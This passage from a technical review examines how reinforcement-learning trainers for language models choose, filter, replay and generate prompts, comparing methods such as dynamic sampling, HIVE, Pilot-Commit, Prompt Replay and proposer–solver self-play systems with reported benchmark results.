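Usable prompts also differ in how much they contribute. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the positive advantages in a GRPO group of *G* responses add up to at most *G*/2, a limit reached when exactly half the responses are correct. In a group of eight, the sum is 4 with four correct responses and about 2.6 with one. The drop is steeper in versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation, such as the one used in *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026), where the sum falls from 2 to about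 0.9. This is why most selection methods favour prompts of medium difficulty, although a large gradient does not guarantee that the policy learns something useful.

Group-based methods need both correct and incorrect responses to a prompt because they compare responses within the group, but a method with a different baseline can avoid this requirement. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate and generate only one response per visit. The advantage is the reward minus this estimate, before rescaling across the batch. If the estimate is 0.9, a correct response has an advantage of 0.1 and an incorrect one −0.9, so the policy can learn from a single response. Older results count for less the more the policy has changed since the prompt was last sampled.

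Xu and Ding's method still gives little weight to very easy and very hard prompts. It draws prompts with a weight of √(*v*(1 − *v*)) + 0.05, where *v* is the estimated pass rate, so a prompt at 0.99 is drawn about a quarter as often as one at 0.5. Qwen3-8B reached nearly the same average accuracy on five sets of competition problems with their method (56.0%) as with GRPO (55.7%). When they took the most common of 32 answers to each problem, their method scored 63.8% and GRPO scored 60.4%.

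### Measurements in both directions

The shrinking pool is a familiar problem in maths training. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on problems with integer answers in *DAPO*, the share of prompts that the policy answered correctly every time kept rising. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run with Qwen3-8B, the share of responses in zero-variance groups, which are either all correct or all incorrect, rose from about 60% to over 80%. Lanchantin and colleagues also had to skip many maths prompts in their online DPO runs because the responses did not include both correct and incorrect answers.

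In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) found the opposite trend in a harder setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which the model takes up to 30 steps. Before training, they collected 100 groups of eight attempts. Every attempt failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14, and the other 61 were mixed. During 60 iterations of GRPO, the zero-variance rate averaged 42% and drifted slowly downward. Zhai and Wang attribute the decline to all-failure groups becoming mixed as the policy learned to succeed on some attempts.

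That explanation fits the idea that hard prompts become usable during training, but the evidence for it is modest. The zero-variance rate swung between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next. Each iteration had only ten groups, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points. The policy also improved little, from 39.5% to 41.5% on 50 held-out tasks. The run shows that the zero-variance rate need not rise during training, but it doesn't establish how fast hard prompts become usable.

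Individual prompts can enter or leave the usable pool even when its size stays the same. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, followed 515 prompts that had mixed outcomes at step 500 or step 1,000 of a run. They classified each prompt by whether it gave a strong gradient, a weak one or none, and a large fraction changed class between the two steps. Some of these changes must be noise, because a prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.05 yields both passes and failures in about a third of groups of eight. Such a prompt would often appear to enter or leave the pool even though the policy had not changed.

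### Filtering prompts after generation

When the pool runs low, developers can add or generate harder prompts, or search the existing prompts more efficiently. DAPO does the latter with *dynamic sampling*. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, generates 16 responses to each and scores them. It discards every group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with more prompts until the buffer is full and then updates the policy, so every update uses the same number of usable prompts.

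Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling to GRPO last, after four other changes had raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30% to 42%. Dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest single gain, though the order of the changes may have affected the gain's size. The researchers report that training did not take much longer overall, because the policy needed fewer updates. They also point out that a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes, so running extra prompts alongside them adds little time.

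The number of extra responses depends on the pass rates. Xu and Ding calculated how many responses a trainer has to generate for one prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. With probability *p* the first response is correct, and the trainer then needs 1/(1 − *p*) more on average to see a failure. With probability 1 − *p* the first is incorrect, and it needs 1/*p* more to see a success. The expected total is

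$$E[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The total is 3 responses at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 100 at 0.01 or 0.99. Xu and Ding present this as the number of responses dynamic sampling needs, but the formula describes a trainer that keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a correct and an incorrect response. DAPO discards the whole group and samples other prompts, so the number it needs depends on the average share of usable groups across the dataset. In the example with 1,000 prompts, 44% are usable early on, and each usable group of eight requires about 18 responses. Later, only 31% are usable, and each usable group requires about 26. The number still rises as the policy masters its prompts, but much less steeply than the formula suggests for the easiest prompts.

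Kim, Yang and colleagues tested whether dynamic sampling is worth the extra computation. They compared DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, with plain GRPO in eight settings, using Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 16 to 128 responses per prompt. In six settings, DAPO needed more responses than GRPO to reach the same accuracy on maths benchmarks, and in the other two it never reached that accuracy. For Qwen3-8B with 64 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.56 million responses and DAPO needed 2.70 million. With the 14B model, a DAPO step took 453 seconds, compared with 248 for GRPO, even with generation spread over 64 processors.

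The comparison somewhat disadvantages DAPO because in six of the eight settings the target was GRPO's own peak, and DAPO processed three times as many prompts as it needed at every step, even when fewer would have filled the batch. The comparison still casts doubt on the claim that the extra sampling adds almost no training time. Dynamic sampling makes each update more informative, but whether it also shortens training depends on how much of the training time goes into generation.

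In long agent tasks, a trainer can abandon a group before it finishes. Zhai and Wang compared the eight attempts in each group after step 10 of 30. If their sequences of actions were nearly identical, the trainer stopped the whole group and left it out of the update, on the assumption that all eight would end the same way. In the 100 groups collected before training, this rule would have stopped 21, of which 17 were zero-variance. In the other four, the model searched drawers in the same order in every attempt, but only some attempts later found the object.

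Stopping groups early made GRPO training 10.7% faster, averaged over four runs. Success on held-out tasks was 2.5 points higher, but one of the four runs got worse, so this may be chance. Zhai and Wang think the gain came from larger updates. The loss is averaged over all responses, including those with zero advantage, which add nothing to the sum. Removing some of these increased the size of the gradient by 16%. However, they used a version of Adam, which largely cancels a constant change in gradient size, so the time saved is the more convincing benefit.

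### Lopsided penalties on hard prompts

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, object that dynamic sampling makes the policy learn the wrong lesson from hard prompts. By their calculation, the filter divides the average advantage of a correct response by *D*<sub>correct</sub> and the average penalty on an incorrect one by *D*<sub>incorrect</sub>, both of which are less than 1:

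$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1 - p^{G-1}, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = 1 - (1-p)^{G-1}$$

Each divisor is the probability that at least one of the other responses in the group has the opposite outcome. At a pass rate of 0.1 with eight responses, the filter multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by 1.00 and the average penalty on incorrect ones by 1.92. A correct response to a hard prompt nearly always has an incorrect one in its group, so the filter hardly ever removes it. An incorrect response is often in a group where all eight are incorrect, which gives it zero advantage. Removing these zeros nearly doubles the average penalty on incorrect responses. With 16 responses, the factor for incorrect responses falls to 1.26. On easy prompts, correct responses receive the larger factor.

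Gan and colleagues' algebra is right, but it does not support their conclusion that the policy learns to avoid the mistakes it has sampled instead of building on its rare correct answers. The groups that the filter removes had no effect on the update anyway, and the advantages within each surviving group are unchanged. They still add up to zero, so the total push towards correct responses equals the total push away from incorrect ones. The average penalty rises only because there are fewer incorrect responses to average over.

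Giving rare successes extra weight still seems to help. Gan and colleagues doubled the advantage of correct responses in groups where fewer than half were correct. After 200 training steps, this version beat DAPO, GRPO and one other method by about 5 points on average across seven maths benchmarks, for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The change also increases the total size of the positive advantages, so the experiment does not show that the gain came from correcting an imbalance caused by dynamic sampling.

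### Predicting usability before generation

Dynamic sampling has to generate the responses it discards. GRESO, another method from 2025, tries to avoid this by using the rewards from a prompt's earlier visits. If the responses have repeatedly all been correct or all been incorrect, GRESO is likely to skip the prompt before generating anything. Collecting these rewards takes no extra computation, but they are only as recent as the prompt's last visit. As Baroian and Berger point out, the trainer also has to complete a full epoch before it has any history to use.

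Wu and colleagues designed HIVE to combine such a history with a check under the current model. It selects prompts as follows:

1. *Consult the history.* Count the most recent visits in a row on which all responses received the same reward, and call this number *z*. Give the prompt a score of *q*<sup>*z*</sup>, but never less than 0.01. The factor *q* lies between 0 and 1, with separate values for prompts that were all correct and all incorrect.
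2. *Draw candidates.* Accept each prompt with a probability that depends 90% on this score and 10% on how uncertain the model was in its earlier responses. Accept every new prompt.
3. *Check the current model.* Run the model once over the text of each candidate prompt, measure how uncertain it is about each next token, and keep the half with the highest average uncertainty.
4. *Generate and filter.* Sample eight responses to each remaining prompt, discard zero-variance groups as DAPO does, and repeat until the batch is full.

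HIVE adjusts *q* during training to keep the share of zero-variance groups near a target, tolerating twice as many all-incorrect groups as all-correct ones. *q* settled at 0.05 to 0.15 for easy prompts and 0.6 to 0.9 for hard ones. With a *q* of 0.75, three failed visits in a row reduce a hard prompt's score to 0.42, while three perfect visits in a row reduce an easy prompt's score to the minimum of 0.01. The rule is based on the assumption that training moves hard prompts into the pool and easy ones out of it.

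The table compares HIVE with dynamic sampling, GRESO and a *pre-filter*, a fixed subset of prompts that Wu and colleagues chose before training. Each cell gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, followed in brackets by the number of responses in millions and the total training time in hours. Training lasted 1,000 steps.

| Model | Dynamic sampling | Pre-filter | GRESO | HIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
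| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 (7.6M, 94 h) | 46.9 (3.3M, 63 h) | 48.1 (3.3M, 64 h) | 48.8 (3.1M, 60 h) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9 (2.4M, 84 h) | 50.4 (1.6M, 62 h) | 59.4 (1.6M, 63 h) | 60.1 (1.5M, 60 h) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.1 (11.4M, 176 h) | 24.5 (5.9M, 89 h) | 33.9 (5.9M, 90 h) | 34.4 (4.8M, 80 h) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.1 (3.0M, 102 h) | 50.7 (1.6M, 62 h) | 54.2 (1.6M, 63 h) | 54.7 (1.5M, 60 h) |
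| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8 (13.1M, 198 h) | 51.6 (6.3M, 111 h) | 58.6 (6.3M, 112 h) | 59.7 (3.9M, 86 h) |

HIVE roughly matched dynamic sampling with 38% to 70% fewer responses. Most of this reduction seems to come from using the history, since GRESO achieved nearly as much without a check under the current model. HIVE reduced the number of responses further, by about 6% for three of the models, 19% for Llama and 38% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

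HIVE's accuracy lead over dynamic sampling on that last model is doubtful. Nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, Math500, where HIVE scored 93.0 and dynamic sampling 82.9. On the other five benchmarks, HIVE leads by an average of only 0.2 points. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on a different problem set, both methods scored about 83 on Math500.

The pre-filter did worse than dynamic sampling for every model, by 1.5 to 10.5 points. It also used fewer responses than dynamic sampling, so GRESO, which had the same budget as the pre-filter, is a fairer comparison. The pre-filter trailed GRESO by 1.2 to 9.4 points, even though Wu and colleagues reported its better result from two sets of training settings. This supports the idea that prompt choices made before training go out of date.

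Some of the pre-filter's deficit may have causes other than staleness. PCL, another baseline, adapts its selection during training by using a second model to predict which prompts are currently of medium difficulty. It still did no better than the pre-filter for two of the five models and only 0.4 points better for a third. It did clearly better for Llama, where it scored 31.0, but remained below GRESO. Adapting the selection is evidently not enough if the predictions or settings are poor.

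The check in step 3 takes 0.8 seconds per iteration, compared with 147 for generation. HIVE uses uncertainty about the wording of the problem to estimate uncertainty about the solution. The two had a correlation of 0.96, but Wu and colleagues calculated this from averages over groups of prompts, which hides most of the variation between individual prompts. Better evidence that the measure is useful comes from replacing it with simple features, such as the prompt's length or its density of mathematical symbols. Average accuracy for the smallest Qwen model then fell from 48.8% to between 43.6% and 45.1%, in one run for each feature.

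### Small trials and solved prompts

Kim, Yang and colleagues use a small trial to estimate whether each prompt is usable. In their method, Pilot-Commit, the trainer draws three times as many prompts as it needs and generates a few responses to each, for example 16 of an eventual 64. It defers prompts with a pass rate below 0.125 to the next epoch and skips those above 0.75. For each of the rest, it generates the remaining 48 responses and trains the policy on all 64. The limits are asymmetric because a hard prompt that the policy sometimes solves will probably soon become more useful, unlike one that it nearly always solves.

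With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy with a third to a half fewer responses than GRPO. With 16 per prompt, the trial used half of each prompt's budget, and the advantage over GRPO nearly disappeared in two of four settings. The upper limit, which makes the trainer skip easy prompts, mattered little. In a test with a 1.5B model, the policy ended up about as accurate without it.

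Pilot-Commit also permanently removes any prompt the policy answers correctly on every trial response. This cut the number of responses per step by 23%, while peak accuracy stayed nearly the same (46.8% and 46.9%). To check that removal was safe, the researchers examined a three-epoch GRPO run, in which 81.2% of the prompts fully solved in the second epoch were still fully solved in the third.

The policy had not necessarily forgotten the other 18.8% of prompts. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.99 has a 15% chance of producing at least one wrong response in a group of 16. A perfect trial does not prove mastery either. At a pass rate of 0.9, all 16 responses are correct 19% of the time, and Pilot-Commit would then permanently remove a prompt that the policy could still learn from.

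Removing easy prompts could also let the policy forget how to solve them. Baroian and Berger argue that training only on medium-difficulty prompts gives the policy no incentive to stay good at the rest. It also prevents the trainer from detecting when a hard prompt has become solvable. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure forgetting on mastered prompts.

Keeping mastered prompts in the pool lets GRPO correct the policy if it starts to fail on them. A group of all-correct responses has no effect on the update, but if the policy's pass rate on a prompt falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance that a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect responses rises from 8% to 57%, and GRPO then corrects the decline. This works only if the trainer still samples the prompt occasionally. HIVE's minimum score and the constant 0.05 in Xu and Ding's weights both ensure this, whereas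 permanent removal prevents it. Benchmark accuracy did not change in the Pilot-Commit experiment, which suggests that forgetting was not a serious problem there, but the policy may still have become worse on the removed prompts.

### Prompt Replay

Instead of searching for usable prompts, a trainer can return to those that were recently usable. Baroian and Berger's method keeps a buffer of prompts without their responses:

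1. After each update, put every prompt with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75 into the buffer.
2. Leave it there for at least ten steps.
3. Fill up to three quarters of a new batch from the buffer, taking prompts with pass rates closest to 0.5 first. Draw the rest from the full dataset.
4. Generate new responses with the current policy and measure the pass rate again. Return the prompt to the buffer if it is still in range, up to a limit of 15 reuses.

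The responses are always fresh, so only the choice of prompts depends on old information. The method draws a share of prompts from the full dataset to limit forgetting and give hard prompts another chance. It estimates difficulty from responses that GRPO has already generated, so it needs no extra ones.

Baroian and Berger tested Llama-3.2-3B on one collection of maths problems and Qwen3-8B on two. Prompt Replay reduced the number of prompts the policy never solved and increased the average size of the advantages. Accuracy at first rose faster than with ordinary sampling, but then it levelled off and the baseline caught up. In two of the three experiments, the researchers ran the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect that their settings reused a small number of prompts too often. They ran each experiment only once, so the late deficit and the smaller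 early gains are both uncertain.

The early gain was largest for Llama, which failed completely on more of the prompts and so had more wasted generation to avoid. The Qwen3-8B run on the harder collection used twice as many processors to generate responses. Generation was then no longer the slowest part of training, so generating fewer responses did not save time. The benefits of the other selection methods also depend on generation being the bottleneck.

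To choose the waiting period, Baroian and Berger first tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All four worked about equally well, which surprised them because they had expected the shortest to cause overfitting. They then trained the model on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did as well as, or better than, a model trained on all 13,000.

Baroian and Berger discarded these results rather than conclude that 32 prompts are enough, because earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models improve at maths even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models do not. The reason is unknown, but if almost any reward improves a model, its scores are weak evidence of which prompts are worth training on. The researchers used other models for their main experiments and warned against relying on Qwen2.5-Math alone to test changes to GRPO.

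The warning applies to much of the evidence on prompt selection. Pilot-Commit's tests of removing solved prompts and HIVE's comparison of uncertainty with simpler features both used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The random-reward finding concerns accuracy gains, so it does not cast doubt on counts of zero-variance groups or generated responses. HIVE's results with Llama and Qwen3 are better evidence that a trainer can skip many prompts without losing accuracy.

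## Adding new prompts during training

When the policy almost always solves or almost always fails most prompts in a pool, adding new prompts can help more than selecting better among the old ones. Suppose that late in training the policy has a pass rate of 0.99 on 900 of 1,000 prompts and 0.01 on the other 100. With eight responses to each, only about 77 prompts would yield both correct and incorrect answers. A selection method could find those 77 with fewer wasted responses, but it could not increase their number. If the developer added 100 problems that the policy solves half the time, about 99 of them would yield both kinds of answer, more than in the whole original pool.

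New prompts are harder to produce than new responses because each one must make sense, suit the policy's current ability and come with a way to judge the answers.

### Three sources of new prompts

The simplest way to get new prompts is to modify existing ones. A developer can vary the baker problem by changing the numbers, adding a second day of sales or asking for the price of the remaining rolls. Changing the numbers also changes the reference answer, so a person or program has to recompute it.

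In preference training, a reward model can score responses to any prompt, so a rewritten prompt needs no reference answer. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) describes an early method for adding such prompts. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. A large gap between the scores suggests that the policy can still learn from the prompt, so a language model rewrites such prompts into new ones for the next round of training. With DPO, the win rate of Gemma 2 9B on Arena-Hard rose from 51.6% after training on the original prompts to 60.1% after a further round with rewritten prompts. The second figure includes additional training, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the new prompts alone.

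Developers can also look for prompts on which the current model fails. For example, if the model adds the number of rolls sold instead of subtracting it, developers can write more problems about sales. In safety training, an attacker model or a team of people writes requests meant to get past the current model's refusals, and the successful ones become training prompts. Irpan and colleagues chose their jailbreak prompts partly in this way, but they compared different sources of responses and did not compare model-specific prompts with a fixed set.

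The third source is a model trained to write tasks that challenge the policy. This model is the *proposer*, and the policy that attempts the tasks is the *solver*. Chen, Wang and Qu call such training "self-play" in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), and call versions that start with only a base model "zero-data". "Zero-data" can mislead, because the developer still supplies instructions and usually a checking program, a search engine or a list of topics.

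Most of this work builds on two designs from 2025. In *Absolute Zero*, a single model both writes the problems and solves them. It writes small Python programs and asks itself to predict an output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. Running the code gives the reference answer. *R-Zero* trains two copies of one base model, one to write mathematical questions and the other to solve them, with no outside check on the answers. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer, even if it is wrong.

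### One proposer–solver cycle

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to optimization modelling, which means turning a description of a practical decision into equations and code. In one example, a factory has 120 units of raw material and 100 hours of labour, and the model must work out how much of each of two products to make for the highest profit. The quantities the model must choose are called variables, and the limits on them are called constraints. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, can then calculate the best achievable value.

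Their system, OPT-Zero, started from Qwen3-8B-Base and used the same weights for the proposer and the solver. It ran 15 cycles with the following steps:

1. *Propose.* The proposer sees one stored problem and has to write a harder one in a different setting. It produces a story, a mathematical formulation and code that solves it. GRPO first trains the proposer on 64 such prompts, and the updated proposer then writes the candidates.
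2. *Check validity.* Gurobi solves the formulation. If there is no solution, or no limit to how good a solution can be, the trainer discards the problem. Otherwise, Gurobi's result becomes the reference answer.
3. *Estimate the pass rate.* The solver sees only the story and makes eight attempts.
4. *Admit.* The trainer drops problems with zero or eight successes. It labels the rest hard (one or two successes), medium (three to six) or easy (seven) and adds them to a buffer of up to 512 problems. It limits how many can share the same structure, and removes easy ones first when the buffer is full.
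5. *Train.* GRPO trains the solver on 64 problems, 80% from the current cycle and 20% from the buffer. In both groups, half the draws go to hard problems, 30% to medium and 20% to easy ones.
6. *Re-estimate difficulty.* The responses generated in step 5 give new pass rates for the problems drawn from the buffer, and the trainer updates their labels.

Step 6 relabels problems with almost no extra compute, because GRPO has already generated and scored the responses. But it relabels only about 13 buffer problems per cycle, so most labels in a full buffer would still come from an earlier solver.

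Many proposals never reach training. Across the 15 cycles, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the valid problems, succeeded one to six times on 32.3%, and succeeded seven or eight times on 12.0%. Some of the rejected problems may have been useful, since a solver with a pass rate of 0.1 fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Others may have had a story that did not match the formulation, which Gurobi cannot detect because the story is not part of its input.

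The answer check can also accept a solution that omits constraints, because it compares only the final values. In one problem from the last cycle, a start-up must choose hackathon projects from nine categories under ten constraints. The cheapest plan takes one project from the cheapest category in each of three required groups, for a total cost of 9. None of the seven upper limits affects this total, so a solver that left out all seven would still be marked correct.

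Despite these gaps, an external program is a relatively strong check. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement worked best with formal verifiers and worst when models assessed themselves.

### Rewarding the proposer

A proposer rewarded only for valid problems can repeat easy ones, and a proposer rewarded only when the solver fails can write impossible ones. Most designs therefore favour problems that the solver sometimes gets right. These problems give GRPO both successes and failures to compare, and a success also suggests that the problem has an answer.

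In *R-Zero*, the reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts agree with its most common answer. In *Absolute Zero*, the reward is one minus the pass rate, but zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Search Self-Play, a 2025 system for models that answer questions with a search engine, also uses one minus the pass rate, even when every attempt fails. It relies on a separate validity check to remove unanswerable questions.

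Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, trained search models with a reward that depends on the number of successes *k* in *n* attempts:

$$R = \frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{if } 0 < k < n, \qquad R = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This reward is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and gave the full reward for any pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside this range the reward falls along a bell curve, and it is zero if no attempt succeeds. The table compares the difficulty rewards for eight attempts, leaving out the smaller rewards for format and coherence.

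| Successes out of 8 | Search Self-Play | π-Play | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The flat top of Tool-R0's reward reduces the effect of chance. A task with a true pass rate of 0.5 yields between two and six successes in 93% of groups, and it earns the full reward in all of those groups. In π-Play, the same range of successes could earn anything from 0.29 to 0.86. However, π-Play pushes the proposer harder towards difficult questions.

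Estimating pass rates while the proposer trains is expensive. In OPT-Zero, it would take eight attempts at each of eight proposals for 64 prompts, or 4,096 attempts per cycle. Jiang and colleagues instead used a reward based on the problem itself:

$$R = R_{\text{valid}} \times R_{\text{code}} \times R_{\text{structure}}$$

The first factor is 0 for an invalid problem and 1 for a valid one. The second is 1 if the proposer's code reproduces Gurobi's result and 0.3 if it doesn't. The third lies between 0.2 and 1 and combines five measures, including the number of variables, the number of constraints and how closely the constraints are linked by shared variables. The size targets start at five variables and five constraints. After each cycle, they move towards the median size of the problems that were medium-hard for the solver, so the pass rate affects the reward indirectly.

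Jiang and colleagues compared this with a proposer trained by DPO to prefer proposals with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75. The structural reward produced better solvers on all six benchmarks, scoring 58.6% against 29.7% on a set of complex linear problems. This is weak evidence against pass-rate rewards, because the comparison also changed the training algorithm from GRPO to DPO on a batch of proposals collected in advance.

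### What training the proposer adds

OPT-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 68.4% to 90.3% on 1,492 test problems. StepORLM, a model of the same size trained on 50,000 curated examples, scored 90.4%. Each ablation removes or simplifies one part of the method.

| Version of OPT-Zero | Test problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.4 |
| Proposer training only | 79.8 |
| Solver training only | 84.3 |
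| No buffer | 83.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward for the solver | 79.9 |
| All-or-nothing reward for the proposer | 86.9 |
| Proposer writes no code | 87.1 |
| Full method | 90.3 |

Training the solver on problems from an untrained proposer accounts for 15.9 of the 21.9 points gained. Training the proposer as well adds the other 6.0 and took 22.9 of the run's 73 hours. Jiang and colleagues take this gain as a sign that the trained proposer writes more informative problems, but at least part of it may come from extra practice. The two roles share their weights, and writing a problem requires the model to write equations and code, the same skills that the benchmarks test. Proposer training alone raised the score by 11.4 points, although the model never practised on a story without its formulation. When the proposer no longer had to write code, the final score fell by 3.2 points.

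The buffer matters about as much as proposer training, but removing it also changes two things, since the solver has no old problems to practise on and the proposer has no example to depart from. Simplifying the solver's reward lowered the score by more than removing either the buffer or proposer training. The full method gives partial credit for incomplete or unsuccessful attempts, so GRPO can still learn from differences within a group of wrong answers. An all-or-nothing reward removes most of that information.

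Tool-R0 is a cleaner test because its proposer and solver have separate weights. Each task consists of a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, such as a flight search with the right dates. In each of three cycles, Acikgoz and colleagues trained the proposer on 2,000 of its own tasks, froze it, had it write 10,000 more, and trained the solver on 2,000 of these. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

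| Version of Tool-R0 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 |
| Proposer and solver share weights | 30.4 |
| Untrained proposer | 41.7 |
| Trained proposer, no difficulty reward | 43.5 |
| Difficulty reward with sharp cut-offs | 44.1 |
| Full method | 47.8 |

The untrained proposer produced 16.8 of the 23.0 points gained, and training it added the other 6.2. Training without the difficulty reward accounted for 1.9 of those points, and including the reward added 4.3. A reward that dropped straight to zero outside the target range added only 0.6 points. Acikgoz and colleagues argue that sharp cut-offs leave the proposer without guidance when it is slightly off target. The main results lack a full analysis of variation, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

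Tool-R0 scored 17.4 points lower when its two roles shared weights, whereas OPT-Zero used shared weights successfully. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute their result to conflicting updates, since one role must explore many kinds of request and the other must make exact calls. The two roles overlap more in OPT-Zero, because each must write a formulation and working code. Jiang and colleagues did not test separate weights, so it is unknown whether shared or separate weights work better for their task.

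Neither set of ablations tests the questions separately from the run that produced them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*. They trained a new solver on each of two proposers' questions, starting from the same checkpoint, so what the original solver had learned could not influence the result. Questions from their own proposer led to higher accuracy on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, than questions from standard Search Self-Play.

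### How difficulty changes over a run

The solver's pass rate during self-play is a poor measure of question difficulty because the solver and the questions change together. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore saved 2,000 questions from the proposer after 50, 100 and 150 training steps, and tested fixed models on all three sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions written after | Starting model | Solver after 50 steps | Solver after 100 steps |
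|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 27.5 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| 100 steps | 27.0 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| 150 steps | 22.9 | 45.1 | 53.3 |

The solver saved after 50 steps scored 12 points lower on the last set of questions than on the first, so the questions had become harder for it. More wrong reference answers would also lower the scores, and the test cannot rule this out. But the solver saved after 100 steps scored 8.2 points higher than the 50-step solver on the last set, although it had never trained on those questions. A better solver must therefore be able to overcome a good part of the added difficulty.

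Longer or more detailed tasks are not necessarily harder. Jiang and colleagues published four example problems from OPT-Zero. The problems grow from two variables and four constraints in the first cycle to nine variables and 15 constraints in the fifth, but those from the tenth and fifteenth cycles are no larger, with 13 and ten constraints. One rule in the tenth-cycle problem allows at most two resources from a group of two, which excludes nothing. Four selected problems cannot show a trend, but they show why a developer should measure pass rates instead of relying on size.

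Progress can also stop. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended Tool-R0 from three cycles to five, the smaller Qwen2.5 models improved quickly in the first cycle and usually peaked around the third, after which their scores levelled off or fell slightly. The 3B model improved more slowly but was still improving after five. After three cycles, the gains were about 15 points for the 0.5B model, 23 for the 1.5B model and 5 for the 3B model. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that small models soon reach the limit of the two roles' combined knowledge. They propose using a stronger model to identify persistent failures and supply the missing knowledge.

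### Getting valid questions in the first place

A difficult question is useful only if its stated answer is correct. Search Self-Play gives the proposer an answer, such as the name of a city, and asks it to search for facts and use them to write a question with that answer. When Wu, Liu and colleagues reproduced the system, only 8.3% of early questions passed its check that they were well formed and answerable.

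Giving the proposer a path of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, improved the process. A path might lead from Einstein to ETH Zurich, then to the city of Zurich, to Switzerland, and finally to Bern, the answer. The proposer no longer had to discover how the facts were connected, and more of its early questions passed the check. The questions were new, but they were based on a fixed collection of 50,000 paths that an outside language model had helped select before training.

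The same path can help score the solver. If the solver gives a wrong answer but mentions Zurich and Switzerland in its reasoning, it has probably made some progress. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave such attempts partial credit of up to 0.3, while a correct answer always earned 1, however the solver reached it.

Tool-R0 has no database or outside program to confirm the correct call. It checks that the chosen tool is one of the available tools and that the call has all the required values, each of which must appear in the request. The current solver then rates whether the call makes sense, and the trainer keeps tasks on which the solver's answers are consistent with the proposed call. These checks catch malformed tasks but can miss a mistake that the proposer and solver share. Acikgoz and colleagues report rare cases in which small models wrote poor tasks that passed every check.

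### Separating new prompts from other causes

A self-play run adds prompts, but it also generates fresh responses and usually involves more training. To isolate the effect of the new prompts, a developer would train two policies with the same method, judge, and number of responses and updates. Both would generate fresh responses, but only one would receive new prompts. None of these self-play studies ran exactly this experiment, though several controlled for some of the other differences.

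The π-Play experiments provide the closest comparison. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning on curated questions, so it trains on new responses to a fixed set of prompts. Dr. Zero is an ordinary self-play method in which a proposer writes the questions. The table gives average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Starting model | Search-R1: curated questions | Dr. Zero: self-written questions |
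|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 39.3 |

Training on self-written questions worked as well as training on curated ones for two models, and better for the largest. The scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so the amount of training may differ between methods. The results are good evidence that a model can do without curated questions in this setting, but weaker evidence that new questions are better.

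π-Play itself scored 39.6 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but its advantage has another source. It adds a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the solver that sees the searches the proposer used to build each question. The teacher guides the solver token by token. Without this guidance, π-Play scored 37.9, about the same as Dr. Zero. The extra gain came from more informative feedback on the questions, and not from having new questions.

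Wu, Liu and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of starting examples, rollout budget and training settings. With Qwen3-8B, standard Search Self-Play raised the average score from 50.9 to 54.9. Improving the questions by giving the proposer the Wikidata paths added 0.3 points, and improving the feedback by giving the solver partial credit added another 0.9, for a final score of 56.1. The paths changed the average little but shifted what the model learned. With them, HotpotQA rose from 57.4 to 59.3, while PopQA, which tests single facts, fell from 58.2 to 55.8.

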